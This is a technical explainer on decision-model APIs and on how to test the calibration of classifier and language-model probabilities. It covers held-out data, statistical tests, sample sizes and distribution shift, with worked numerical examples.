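Microsoft-Decision-1 also appeared in October. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, reports that the model costs the same per input token as Jev and handles yes-or-no questions, multiple choice and ratings. It can also grade the answers and actions of other AI systems.

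Strands Decider 2B has about 2 billion parameters, and users can run it on their own computers. It has a trained read-out head, a final layer that turns the network's internal state into scores for the answers. Developers had also started recreating Jev with open-weight models within a week of its announcement. One such project, Kev, offers versions of Qwen 3.5 in three sizes.

### What the makers have disclosed

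Strands Decider 2B, the open model, is the best documented. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, report that it shares its base model with Qwen3.5-2B, a general language model, and was trained partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs. Distillation brings the small model's probabilities closer to the larger model's, which may be poorly calibrated. If the larger model assigns 90% to answers that are right 75% of the time, the small one will learn to assign them 90% too, unless another part of its training corrects this.

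Microsoft has disclosed that it started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. The company trained it further to score the listed answers in a single pass. It plans to move the product to its own models and to OpenAI's. A new base model could change the probabilities even if the interface stays the same, so users would have to check their thresholds again after the switch.

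OpenAI names its underlying model but, according to Piccolo and colleagues, the makers of closed decision models have not published how they compute the probabilities. The systems might use label scoring behind a new interface. If so, they could have the same problems, such as a bias toward certain labels or positions in the list.

Jev's origins are the least documented of the four. Almeida says that TypeSafe built a new architecture and a new training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. He describes the method's goal as "epistemically honest probabilities", which doesn't specify the reward. A reward that includes a proper score, like the one in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, would fit the method's name, but so would several other methods, so the name alone is not evidence that Jev's probabilities are calibrated.

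Some of the companies' claims are not about calibration. Almeida explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is closer to discrimination, since a badly overconfident model can also fit that description. Microsoft claims the highest accuracy on 36 benchmarks with nearly 150,000 questions that it kept out of training, but the most accurate model can still give poor probabilities. Smith says independent tests of Microsoft's claims remain limited.

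OpenAI's customers have reported good results on a small scale. A manager at the storage company Box said that the Decisions API chose where to send 30 insurance certificates about five times faster than OpenAI's ordinary API and just as accurately. Box sends cases with lower confidence to human reviewers, so it relies on the probabilities as well as the choices. Thirty cases are too few to measure the accuracy of those probabilities precisely. If all 30 had a stated probability of 90%, the observed frequency would have a standard error of 5.5 percentage points.

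### Whether a decision model can hallucinate

Almeida writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate, which is true in a narrow sense. A decision model can only return options from the list or numbers on the scale, so it can't make up a court case, a reference or a department. This matters for software, which might otherwise crash or send a message to a department that doesn't exist.

The model can still choose wrongly from the list. If the email is about a broken lamp and the model gives "billing" a probability of 97%, the shop receives a confident false statement, just as it would from a chatbot. This is arguably a hallucination by the usual definition, which is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. It is harder to notice in one respect, because the output contains no explanation to check. Willison points out that Jev doesn't show which part of a message made it look like spam.

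The list may also omit the right answer. Suppose the options are billing, delivery and technical support, and a customer reports a stolen password. If the three probabilities must add up to 1, the model has to recommend a department even when none is suitable. It might return 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. These numbers don't show that the list is incomplete, and a system that accepts any option above 0.6 would choose technical support.

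Adding "none of these" to the list helps only if the model gives it a high probability when none of the listed departments is right. One can test this with labelled cases by deleting the right department from the list and checking whether the probability moves to "none of these" or to a wrong department. One can also ask a separate yes-or-no question about each department. Those probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so all three can be low.

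Calibration has no meaning for a question without a defined outcome. Willison asked Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "Good city?", and Cupertino ranked first and East Palo Alto last. The results look like probabilities, but no event could show that 0.8 was too high for Cupertino. Someone would first have to define the outcome, for example as the share of residents who would recommend the city in a survey. Willison worries that such numbers could hide bias if companies used them to rank job applicants.

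A model that only chooses from fixed lists can still produce invented text. Willison describes jevchat, a program by Kyle Pena that repeatedly asks Jev to choose the next symbol in a reply from a fixed list, then adds that symbol to the text. The result is a terrible chatbot, but it writes sentences, and those sentences can be false.

### Classifiers, language models or both

Jevchat works because a language model already makes this kind of choice at every step, with its vocabulary as the list of options. A language model and a classifier therefore differ less in the calculation than in the list of options, the training and what the user receives.

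Piccolo and colleagues define decision models by their interface rather than by any mechanism. They trace decision models to earlier ways of using language models as classifiers, including label scoring and constrained decoding, which restricts the generated text to permitted outputs. They found that Strands Decider 2B performed better than a general model of the same size, and attributed the difference to its training, not to the decision format.

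A decision model is a classifier in the ordinary sense. At least three of the four systems are also language models, because their makers started from Qwen models or GPT-6 Luna. Jev's maker has not disclosed whether Jev is one too, but that is a fair guess because it reads instructions in plain language and answers questions on subjects that its users choose.

Unlike a conventional classifier, though, a decision model usually has no labelled examples for the question it is asked, which matters for calibration. A spam filter learns from labelled emails how common spam is. A decision model gets a new question and a new list with each request, and has to infer from the wording what counts as a yes and how common a yes is likely to be. A bank that asks whether a transaction is fraudulent may have one fraud in 1,000 transactions, while another user may ask the same question only about transactions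 that a human has already marked as suspicious.

Training a decision model with a proper score, even on plenty of data, calibrates it only on average over the training questions. Suppose the model returns 80% equally often on two questions, and is right 95% of the time on one and 65% on the other. Its 80% is calibrated over both questions together, but it is 15 percentage points too low for a user who asks only the first question and 15 points too high for a user who asks only the second.

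## Testing calibration on data the model has not seen

A bank that wants to know whether a model's probabilities are well calibrated for its own fraud detection has to check them against labelled cases that nobody has used to build or adjust the model. This is because a flexible model can look perfectly calibrated on cases it has already seen.

### Why training data mislead

If an event happens in 70% of cases, whatever the inputs, a model can score perfectly on its training data and poorly on new data. One such model memorises its training cases and predicts a probability of 1 or 0 for each new case, copying the label of the most similar training case. On the training data, every prediction matches its label, so ECE and the Brier score are both zero. On new data, the model predicts 1 for about 70% of cases, and the event happens in 70% of these, a gap of 0.30. It predicts 0 for the rest,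 and the event also happens in 70% of these, a gap of 0.70. ECE is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The Brier score is also 0.42, twice the 0.21 from always predicting 70%.

The difference is usually smaller. *A simple nomogram for predicting in-hospital mortality in patients with sepsis-induced coagulopathy* reports a calibration error of 0.036 on the patients used to fit the model, 0.066 on test patients and 0.088 on an outside group from Chongqing.

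Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration* that comparing the average prediction with the base rate doesn't help on training data either, because the two match there anyway, as they do in logistic regression.

### Three separate sets of cases

The standard remedy is to split the labelled cases into a training set for fitting the model, a recalibration set for fitting the recalibration function, and a test set for measuring the result. The experiments for *T-Cal*, for example, used 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs that the networks had not trained on, 10,000 for recalibration and 40,000 for testing.

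People sometimes merge the last two sets to save data, which can make the test worthless. Isotonic regression replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its block, so if we fit it on the test set, ECE on that set is exactly zero however bad the model is. Platt scaling on logits fits a slope and an intercept, so a later check of slope and intercept on the same cases will find no error. Temperature scaling distorts the scores less, since fitting one number on 1,000 cases makes the log loss look only about 0.001 better than it is. But a test on those same cases still can't show that they need a different temperature.

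Choosing counts as fitting too. Someone who tries 20 prompts on the test set and reports the one with the lowest ECE has partly selected for luck. The user of a commercial language model has no training set to keep apart, but the choice of prompt, worked examples and recalibration method should all use the recalibration set. (Public test questions may also be in the model's pretraining text, in which case they are not new to it.)

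With only a few hundred labelled cases, a three-way split leaves too little for each purpose. Cross-fitting uses the data more fully:

1. Divide the cases into five parts.
2. Train the model on four parts and record its predictions for the fifth.
3. Repeat until every case has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
4. Fit the recalibration function on all these predictions together.

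Testing the recalibrated probabilities requires another loop around the whole procedure. Each pass sets aside a different part of the data, runs all four steps on the rest, and tests on the part set aside. The result shows how well calibrated the procedure's models are on average, across several slightly different models. The final model, trained on all the cases, may be a little better or worse calibrated.

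Related cases have to stay in the same part of the split. *TRW* (2026) evaluates predictions about whether evacuation routes stay open in simulated missions, and one mission produces many predictions. Its five-way split keeps all the predictions from one random seed together, so a mission can't be in both the fitting data and the held-out data. It uses the ECE on the fitted data to check that the software works, and draws conclusions only from the held-out results.

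### Testing the total and the slope

ECE measures the size of a calibration error, but *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) notes that it doesn't show whether chance could explain the error. To test this statistically, researchers assume that the model is perfectly calibrated and calculate a p-value, the probability under that assumption of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. By convention, they reject the assumption if the p-value is below 0.05.

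Different tests detect different errors, and the 100 predictions used earlier to explain ECE show how much this matters. The model gave 60 of them a probability of 0.9, and 48 of those were right. It gave the other 40 a probability of 0.6, and 26 of those were right.

The simplest test, of calibration-in-the-large, compares the number of events with the sum of the probabilities:

z = (Σ yᵢ − Σ pᵢ) / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

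The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of events if the probabilities are right and the cases are independent. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) applies this test to a classifier of asteroid sightings. It treats z values between about −2 and 2 as consistent with calibration, and values beyond 3 in either direction as a systematic error. In our example, the model predicted 54 + 24 = 78 right answers and got 74. The standard deviation is √15, or 3.9, so z is −1.03 and the p-value is 0.30. The test detects probabilities that are too high or too low overall, but misses errors that cancel, as they partly do here.

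The statistician David Cox proposed a more informative test in 1958. It fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the logits of the stated probabilities:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and P is the fitted one. If the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1, the two are equal and the test has detected no miscalibration. A slope below 1 means overconfidence, because the stated probabilities have to move towards 50% to match the outcomes. A slope above 1 means underconfidence.

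This is the same equation as Platt scaling, used to diagnose instead of repair. It also contains temperature scaling. Dividing a logit by T is the same as multiplying it by 1/T, and both methods choose the number that minimises log loss. If the intercept is fixed at zero, then

β = 1/T

and a fitted temperature of 1.4 corresponds to a slope of 0.71. The two part ways when the intercept is free. In our example the slope is 0.66 without an intercept, for a temperature of 1.51, while Platt scaling gave a slope of 0.43 and an intercept of 0.45.

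To get a p-value, we multiply the reduction in average log loss by twice the number of cases. The fit lowers average log loss from 0.588 to 0.559, so the product is about 5.8. Comparing this with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each fitted number, gives a p-value of 0.056. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) extends the test to c classes, with 2(c − 1) fitted numbers.

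When the slope and intercept are fitted together, the intercept describes only cases with a stated probability of 50%. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* fits them this way and interprets a positive intercept as a sign that the probabilities are too low. In our example the intercept is positive, yet the probabilities are too high on average. To measure the overall error, we fix the slope at 1 and fit the intercept alone, as *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026) does. This gives −0.25, so the true odds are about 0.78 times the stated odds.

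A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration either, because a model that doubles the true odds in every case also has a slope of 1. Stevens and Poppe raised this kind of objection in a 2018 abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, after finding that 30 of 40 recent papers interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues warn that the calibration curve can stray from the diagonal even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1.

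As with written zeros, stated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have to be replaced before fitting. The Pump.fun study uses limits of 0.00000001 and 0.99999999. If a decision model returns 0.0 because it rounds to one decimal, the lower limit turns that answer into a logit of −18, and a single case where the event happens anyway can have a large influence on the slope. A limit that reflects the rounding, such as 0.025, makes more sense.

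### Spiegelhalter's z and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

David Spiegelhalter's test, from 1986, asks whether the Brier score is what it should be if the stated probabilities are right. A calibrated prediction of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which averages 0.150 in our example, while the actual score is 0.194. The test divides the difference by its standard deviation, which simplifies to

z = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √(Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

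Here z is 4.4/1.96 = 2.2, and the p-value is 0.025. A positive z means overconfidence. The factor 1 − 2p gives most weight to extreme predictions and none to predictions of 50%. It also changes sign at 50%, so this test can miss a model whose probabilities are all too high. If 100 predictions of 0.9 and 100 of 0.1 are all 10 percentage points too high, the two groups' contributions cancel and z is zero. Comparing the total number of events with the number predicted would reveal this error.

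The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, common in medicine, sorts the cases by stated probability and divides them into groups, usually ten. It then computes

H = Σ (O_g − E_g)² / (n_g p̄_g(1 − p̄_g))

where group g has n_g cases, O_g events, E_g expected events and an average stated probability of p̄_g. On new data, we compare H with a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as groups. On the data used to fit a logistic regression, there are two fewer. With our two groups, H is 36/5.4 + 4/9.6 = 7.1.

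These are the results of all four tests on the same 100 predictions.

| Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | −1.03 | 0.30 |
| Cox's intercept and slope | 5.8 | 0.056 |
| Spiegelhalter's z | 2.2 | 0.025 |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow, two groups | 7.1 | 0.029 |

Two of the four tests reject calibration, so anyone who runs all four and reports only the most convenient one can reach either conclusion. It is therefore important to choose the test before seeing the results.

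Van Calster and colleagues recommend against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Its groups are arbitrary, its p-value doesn't indicate the type or size of the error, and it has low statistical power, so it often misses real errors. *A radiomics–deep learning nomogram integrating intratumoral and peritumoral DCE-MRI features* describes a breast cancer model that passed the test on both training patients (p = 0.274) and held-out patients (p = 0.115). Yet the model's calibration slope was 1.22 on the training patients, which indicates underconfidence, and 0.82 on the held-out patients, which indicates overconfidence.

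In very large samples the test has the opposite problem. If 91,000 of 100,000 predictions of 0.90 come true, H is 111 for that group alone and the p-value is practically zero, although an error of one percentage point rarely matters. Researchers can also explain away a result they dislike. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification* describes a model that predicts kidney injury in sepsis patients. The model passed the test on its training data (p = 0.106) but failed it on validation data (p = 0.002). The paper attributes the failure partly to the test's sensitivity to sample size and calls the model adequately calibrated. That may be right, but if a failed test can be set aside for this reason, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the model.

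### Tests for errors of any shape

A model's probabilities can be too high at 62%, too low at 66% and too high again at 70%. Cox's test can't detect such a pattern because it fits a straight line on the logit scale. *T-Cal*, which was designed to detect it, computes a squared calibration error, corrected for chance, with 2 bins, then 4, 8 and so on. For each number of bins, it draws thousands of sets of artificial outcomes from the stated probabilities to find how large the error gets when the model is calibrated. It rejects calibration if the observed error is too large for any number of bins, using a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated tests.

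In simulations with errors that alternated in this way, *T-Cal* detected much smaller errors than Cox's test or an ECE with a fixed number of bins, and neither of those improved with more data. On the ImageNet photographs, one network had an ECE of 0.62% after recalibration with a polynomial and 0.63% after isotonic regression. *T-Cal* rejected calibration only after isotonic regression, so nearly identical ECEs can come from errors of different shapes.

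*T-Cal* proves that if the error can switch between too high and too low arbitrarily fast as the predicted probability changes, no test does better than guessing, however many cases it uses. Its guarantee of detecting errors therefore assumes that the calibration curve is fairly smooth, though its limit on false alarms doesn't need this assumption. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of classes grows. For one standard degree of smoothness, halving the smallest detectable error takes about 6 times as many cases when there are two classes and about 90 times as many when there are ten.

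In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) test calibration without bins. They sort the cases by stated probability, multiply each case's error (outcome minus prediction) by its neighbour's, and average the products. If the model is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel on average, so the expected result is zero. If nearby predictions err in the same direction, it is positive. One version of their test has a guaranteed false alarm rate at any sample size, but the guarantee makes it less sensitive. With 1,000 predictions near 0.7, it rejects calibration only if the estimated calibration error is about 17 percentage points or more. They also offer an approximate version for large samples.

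### How many cases are enough

The number of labelled cases determines how small an error a test can find. To estimate an observed frequency near p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, we need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a frequency near 0.90 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 cases, which rounds up to 139. All of them must have a stated probability near 0.90.

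| Frequency near | Within 0.05 | Within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 385 | 2,401 |
| 0.70 | 323 | 2,017 |
| 0.90 | 139 | 865 |

If one prediction in ten is near 0.90, a random sample needs about 1,390 labelled cases to include 139 of them. When labelling takes much more effort than running the model, it is better to run the model on a large unlabelled collection first, then label 139 randomly chosen cases from those near 0.90. This gives a fair estimate of calibration near 0.90, but overall figures such as the Brier score would need weights to correct for the selection.

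Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how much calibration results can vary between small validation studies. They took a model of deterioration in covid-19 patients, assumed that its probabilities were exactly right, and simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each. Among patients with a stated risk of 90%, the observed frequency of deterioration ranged from about 60% to 100%. Among those with a stated risk below 5%, it ranged from about 0% to 30%.

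A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 cases with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues calculate that testing the covid-19 model requires 949 patients, 408 of them with the event, for a 95% confidence interval on the slope that is 0.3 wide. Reducing the width to 0.2 would require 2,137 patients and narrow the range of the simulated curves only a little. The required number is also larger when most of the predictions are close together, because the slope is then harder to estimate.

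Their general advice is to simulate before collecting data. One takes a plausible set of predictions, draws outcomes as if the model were calibrated, plots about 100 calibration curves at the planned sample size, and checks how much the curves vary near the probabilities where decisions change.

### Why passing a test is weak evidence

A p-value above 0.05 does not prove that a model is calibrated, because almost any model will pass a test on few cases. In *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, one set of forecasts for 18 economics experiments passed Spiegelhalter's test with a p-value of 0.15, even though its Brier score was slightly worse than the base rate's. Papers often treat such a p-value as proof of calibration, and *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate* states that it means accepting the hypothesis of good calibration.

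A confidence interval shows how little evidence there may be behind an estimated calibration slope. *Development and internal validation of a parsimonious model for neurological deterioration* compares two models of how stroke patients fare after treatment. The main model had a slope of 0.73, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.89, which is evidence of overconfidence because the whole interval is below the ideal value of 1. The simpler model's slope of 1.13 was closer to 1, but its interval ran from −2.4 to 5.5. The paper rightly does not present this as evidence of good calibration.

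Unlike a standard calibration test, an equivalence test presumes that the model's calibration error is too large unless the data show otherwise. The user first chooses a margin, the largest error that would be harmless in practice. A simple method is then to compute a 90% confidence interval for the error and accept the model only if the whole interval lies within the margin. A model whose true error is at or beyond the margin passes at most about 5% of the time.

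This takes more data. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points at a stated probability of 0.90. With 139 cases, the 90% interval extends 4.2 points in each direction, so the model passes only if the observed frequency is within 0.8 points of 0.90. A perfectly calibrated model would pass only about one time in four. To give it an 80% chance of passing, we need about 309 cases.

The equivalence margin should depend on the decision the probabilities are used for. If a shop refunds automatically above 80%, it hardly matters whether a stated 95% is really 91%, but if a stated 82% is really 78%, refunds could be unprofitable. *T-Cal* includes a version of its test that tolerates a small calibration error. A model that passes may still have a larger error that the test failed to detect, so this version doesn't replace an equivalence test.

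### Uncertainty and repeated cases

For most measures, the easiest way to get an interval is the bootstrap. We draw a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. We recompute the measure and repeat this at least 1,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models, we compute the difference between their scores on the same resampled cases each time, because cases that are hard for one model are often hard for the other.

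The bootstrap works well for the Brier score and Cox's slope but poorly for ordinary ECE. Sampling noise already makes ECE too high, and resampling adds more noise to every bin, so the whole bootstrap interval for a well-calibrated model can lie above the true value.

All these formulas assume independent cases. A test set with 100 emails copied ten times each has 1,000 rows but only as much information as 100. The same problem occurs in milder form when many questions concern one document or many transactions come from one customer. If each group has m cases whose errors have a correlation of r, the effective number of cases is roughly

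n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 1,000 questions, 20 per document, and a correlation of 0.2 between questions from the same document, the effective sample size is 1,000/4.8, or about 208. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole documents instead of single questions. Exact and near copies should be removed before splitting the data, since a test case with a copy in the training set isn't new to the model.

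Some systems return different scores for identical requests. *Pinocchio* (2026) found that the decision model Jev does this, which changed its AUROC by roughly 0.02 from run to run. Averaging the scores from several calls would reduce this variation, but the averages may be calibrated differently from single scores, so the test should use single calls if the finished product will.

### Subgroups and wrong labels

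Errors in different groups can cancel in the total, just as errors at different probabilities can. For a decision model, the first groups to check are the separate questions. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* checked a hospital model's calibration by race, gender, hospital, hospital type and insurance.

Checking many groups produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a threshold of 0.05, a perfectly calibrated model fails in at least one group 64% of the time. The malnutrition study used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 groups a model would fail in a group only if the p-value were below 0.0025. This stricter threshold makes real errors in small groups hard to detect, and the report should say that the results for those groups are inconclusive.

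It helps to decide before testing what will count as a problem. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) tested a predictor of whether AI agents will succeed, holding out one of ten language models at a time. One of its preset criteria was a calibration gap of at least 0.10 in at least three models with 20 or more decisions each. With only 20 decisions and a true rate of 70%, the standard error is about 0.10, so a gap that large in a single model could easily be due to chance.

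Some probability ranges may also contain almost no predictions. In *TRW*, 86% of about 300,000 predictions were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and only 1.2% were between 0.2 and 0.8. The paper therefore makes no claim about calibration in this middle range, despite the large sample.

Wrong labels make a good model look overconfident. If a share e of labels are flipped at random, a calibrated prediction of p has an apparent frequency of

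p + e(1 − 2p)

If 5% of the labels are wrong, calibrated predictions of 0.90 seem to come true 86% of the time, and calibrated predictions of 0.99 only 94% of the time. Recalibrating to these labels would make the probabilities worse. The rate of wrong labels can be estimated by having two people independently label a random sample. If each is wrong 5% of the time, they will disagree on about 9.5% of two-class cases.

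Labels from another language model are riskier, because the two models may make the same mistakes, which would make the tested model look better than it is. Missing labels can also distort the result. A bank learns whether a borrower defaults only if it grants the loan, so it has no outcomes for the applicants that the model rated worst. *TRW* avoided this problem by labelling every proposed route, including those the system would have rejected.

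### Models that hide their probabilities

Some APIs return only the answer, without probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, September 2026) shows how to test calibration in this situation with one request per case. The method needs an API with a logit bias setting, which adds a chosen number to the logit of one token.

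Suppose the model must answer A for yes or B for no and always picks the more likely one. Subtracting ln(t/(1 − t)) from the logit of A makes the model answer A only if its original probability for A was at least t. For t = 0.8, the number to subtract is 1.39, and one request then shows whether the hidden probability is at least 0.8.

We estimate the Brier score by drawing a new random threshold t between 0 and 1 for every case. If the event happened and the hidden probability is below t, the penalty is 2(1 − t). If it didn't happen and the probability is at least t, the penalty is 2t. Otherwise the penalty is zero. For a case where the event happened and the hidden probability is s, the average penalty over all thresholds is (1 − s)², which is its Brier score. With 1,000 cases, the random thresholds add at most 0.018 to the standard error.

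Plaud and colleagues' method can fit a temperature in a similar way. They tested it on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, hiding the models' probabilities from the method. With 1,024 questions for recalibration and one request per case, it achieved over 98% of the improvement from ordinary temperature scaling. Reconstructing each hidden probability required five or six requests per case to match that result.

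The method handles only two possible answers, and its estimates of the calibration error improve more slowly with extra data than they would if the probabilities were visible. It also doesn't work with APIs that lack a logit bias setting.

### A test protocol

The following steps suit a classifier, a language model or a decision model.

1. Define the event so that two people would label it the same way, and describe the cases on which the model will be used. For a refund question, the event might be "a human agent would approve a refund", and the cases all emails to the shop in a normal month.
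2. Before looking at any results, write down the main test, the subgroups, the margin of harmless error and the probabilities at which decisions change. Calculate or simulate the number of cases needed.
3. Collect the cases at random from that population. Remove copies, then split by customer, document or other natural group into recalibration and test sets, with a training set if you are building the model yourself.
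4. Have people label the cases without seeing the model's output, and have a second person label a random sample of 200 or so to estimate the error rate.
5. Choose the prompt and recalibration method using only the recalibration set. Then fix the model version, prompt, settings and recalibration function.
6. Run the test set once, in the way the product will run. Keep a record of every failed request and unreadable answer, and send some requests several times to see how much the output varies.
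7. Report the Brier score and log loss next to those of the base rate, and the AUROC. Add the total count, Cox's slope and a reliability diagram with the number of cases in each bin. Give intervals that allow for groups of related cases.
8. Run the planned subgroup checks with a correction for their number.
9. Compare the 90% interval for the calibration error with the margin. At a stated 0.90 and a margin of 5 points, an interval for the observed frequency from 0.87 to 0.93 is a pass and one from 0.79 to 0.84 is a failure. An interval from 0.84 to 0.92 leaves the question open. If you plan to add cases after an open result, set the rule for doing so in step 2, because repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false pass.
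10. If the model fails, you can add the test cases to the recalibration set and fit a new function, but then you need fresh cases to test it.

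## Calibration on new populations and future events

A model that passes every step of this protocol has been tested only on the population that supplied the cases. If we split one hospital's records at random, the same doctors, scanners and mix of patients appear in the training, recalibration and test sets. We therefore learn little about how the model would perform at another hospital, or at the same one in two years.

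Medical researchers distinguish internal validation, on patients from the same source, from external validation, on patients from other places or later years. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models that predict the risk of heart disease or stroke within ten years. QRISK2 was developed from British patient records, while NICE Framingham adapted a model developed decades earlier in a town in Massachusetts. On 2 million British patients, the two discriminated about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would have qualified under NICE Framingham, compared with 110 under QRISK2.

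### When only the base rate changes

Suppose a team develops a classifier on 500 sick and 500 healthy people. A finding on a scan appears in 200 of the sick people (40%) and 50 of the healthy people (10%). The classifier gives everyone with the finding a probability of 0.80 of being sick. That probability is calibrated, because 200 of the 250 people with the finding are sick.

A family doctor now uses the classifier on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick. If the finding is as common in each group as before, 40 sick patients and 90 healthy ones have it. The probability that a patient with the finding is sick is now 40/130, or 0.31, but the classifier still gives 0.80.

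The same correction works for any prediction. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease are the base-rate odds multiplied by how many times more common the finding is among the sick, which is four in both places. If π is the old base rate and π′ the new one, then

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

In the example, the old odds are 4 and the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the new odds are 4/9. This is equivalent to subtracting ln 9, or 2.20, from every logit. A predicted probability of 0.95 becomes 0.68, and 0.50 becomes 0.10. The ranking of the patients stays the same, so the problem doesn't show up in the AUROC. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it leaves 0.50 unchanged.

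The correction requires the new base rate, π′, but no labelled patients. If no statistics on the rate exist, we can estimate it from how often the finding appears. The finding should appear in a fraction 0.40π′ + 0.10(1 − π′) of all patients, so if 13% have it, we estimate π′ as 10%. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for 1,000 patients.

### Changes in the inputs or in what they mean

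Label shift is a change in the base rate alone. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of the outcome for any given input stays the same. A model that gave the right probability for every input would remain calibrated under covariate shift, but few models are that accurate.

Suppose a model ignores smoking and gives every patient with a cough a 30% risk of some disease. Half of these patients smoke and have a risk of 50%, and the other half have a risk of 10%, so the model is calibrated. At a hospital where 80% of patients with a cough smoke, the true rate is 42%. We can correct this by counting each smoker in the old data 1.6 times and each non-smoker 0.4 times, to match the new hospital's mix, and then recalibrating on the weighted cases. This requires knowing who smokes at the new hospital, but not who has the disease. The method fails for patients unlike anyone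 in the old data, because there are no similar cases to weight more heavily.

In concept shift, the chance of the outcome changes for the same input. A new drug might halve the number of deaths among patients whose records look just like last year's. The records alone don't reveal this change, so correcting for it requires new labelled cases. If the change is roughly the same for everyone on the logit scale, adding one constant to every logit may be enough, and estimating that constant takes fewer cases than fitting a full recalibration function.

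Unlabelled data often can't show which kind of change has happened. Suppose the finding on the scan now appears in 19% of the family doctor's patients instead of 13%. If the disease has become more common, the base rate is now 30%, and a patient with the finding has a 63% chance of being sick. If a new scanner is producing more false alarms instead, the base rate is still 10%, and the chance is only 21%. Corrections that need no labels are reliable only if they assume the right kind of change, so at least a small sample from the new population is worth labelling.

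### Experiments with shifted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested their accuracy and calibration on distorted versions, with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Both accuracy and calibration declined as the distortions got stronger. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, gave a low ECE under mild distortion but a much higher one under strong distortion. It was still better than no recalibration.

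Ensembles performed best. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten copies of a network from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities. This helps because the copies tend to disagree about unfamiliar images. If three networks are 95% sure an image is a cat and two are 95% sure it is a dog, the average probability for "cat" is only 59%. Five networks gave most of the benefit that 50 did. A single larger network did not help under medium or strong distortion.

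In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested two similar language models, BERT and RoBERTa. On texts from a different source than the training data, the two models' calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of the comparison models. Temperature scaling reduced the error further on texts from the same source as the training data. Label smoothing helped on texts from other sources, probably because it lowers confidence in general and accuracy tends to be lower on those texts.

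The problem persists in newer models. Laplace AI Research's *Tarot-Draw 1.7B* describes a small model from 2026 that takes a question about the future and returns a probability. The developer trained a Qwen3 language model on 81,870 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The developer also tested the model on questions from two other prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. Murphy's formula gives the reliability values for those two markets from the published scores.

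| Market | Questions | Brier score | Base-rate Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 3,000 | 0.180 | 0.239 | 0.0004 | 0.059 |
| Kalshi | 1,219 | 0.195 | 0.223 | 0.021 | 0.049 |
| Polymarket | 3,000 | 0.220 | 0.187 | 0.037 | 0.0045 |

The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency, calculated as the square root of reliability, was about 2 percentage points on Manifold, 14 on Kalshi and 19 on Polymarket. Laplace AI Research concludes that every new market needs its own recalibration. On Polymarket, however, recalibration could do little more than bring the score close to that of always predicting the base rate, because the model barely separated questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no. Many of the Polymarket questions concern sports scores or price thresholds, which the developer considers beyond the model's abilities.

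Kalshi's average also depends on the mix of topics. Its resolution was 0.114 for politics, about twice Manifold's, but 0.0065 for elections, many of which were between obscure local candidates.

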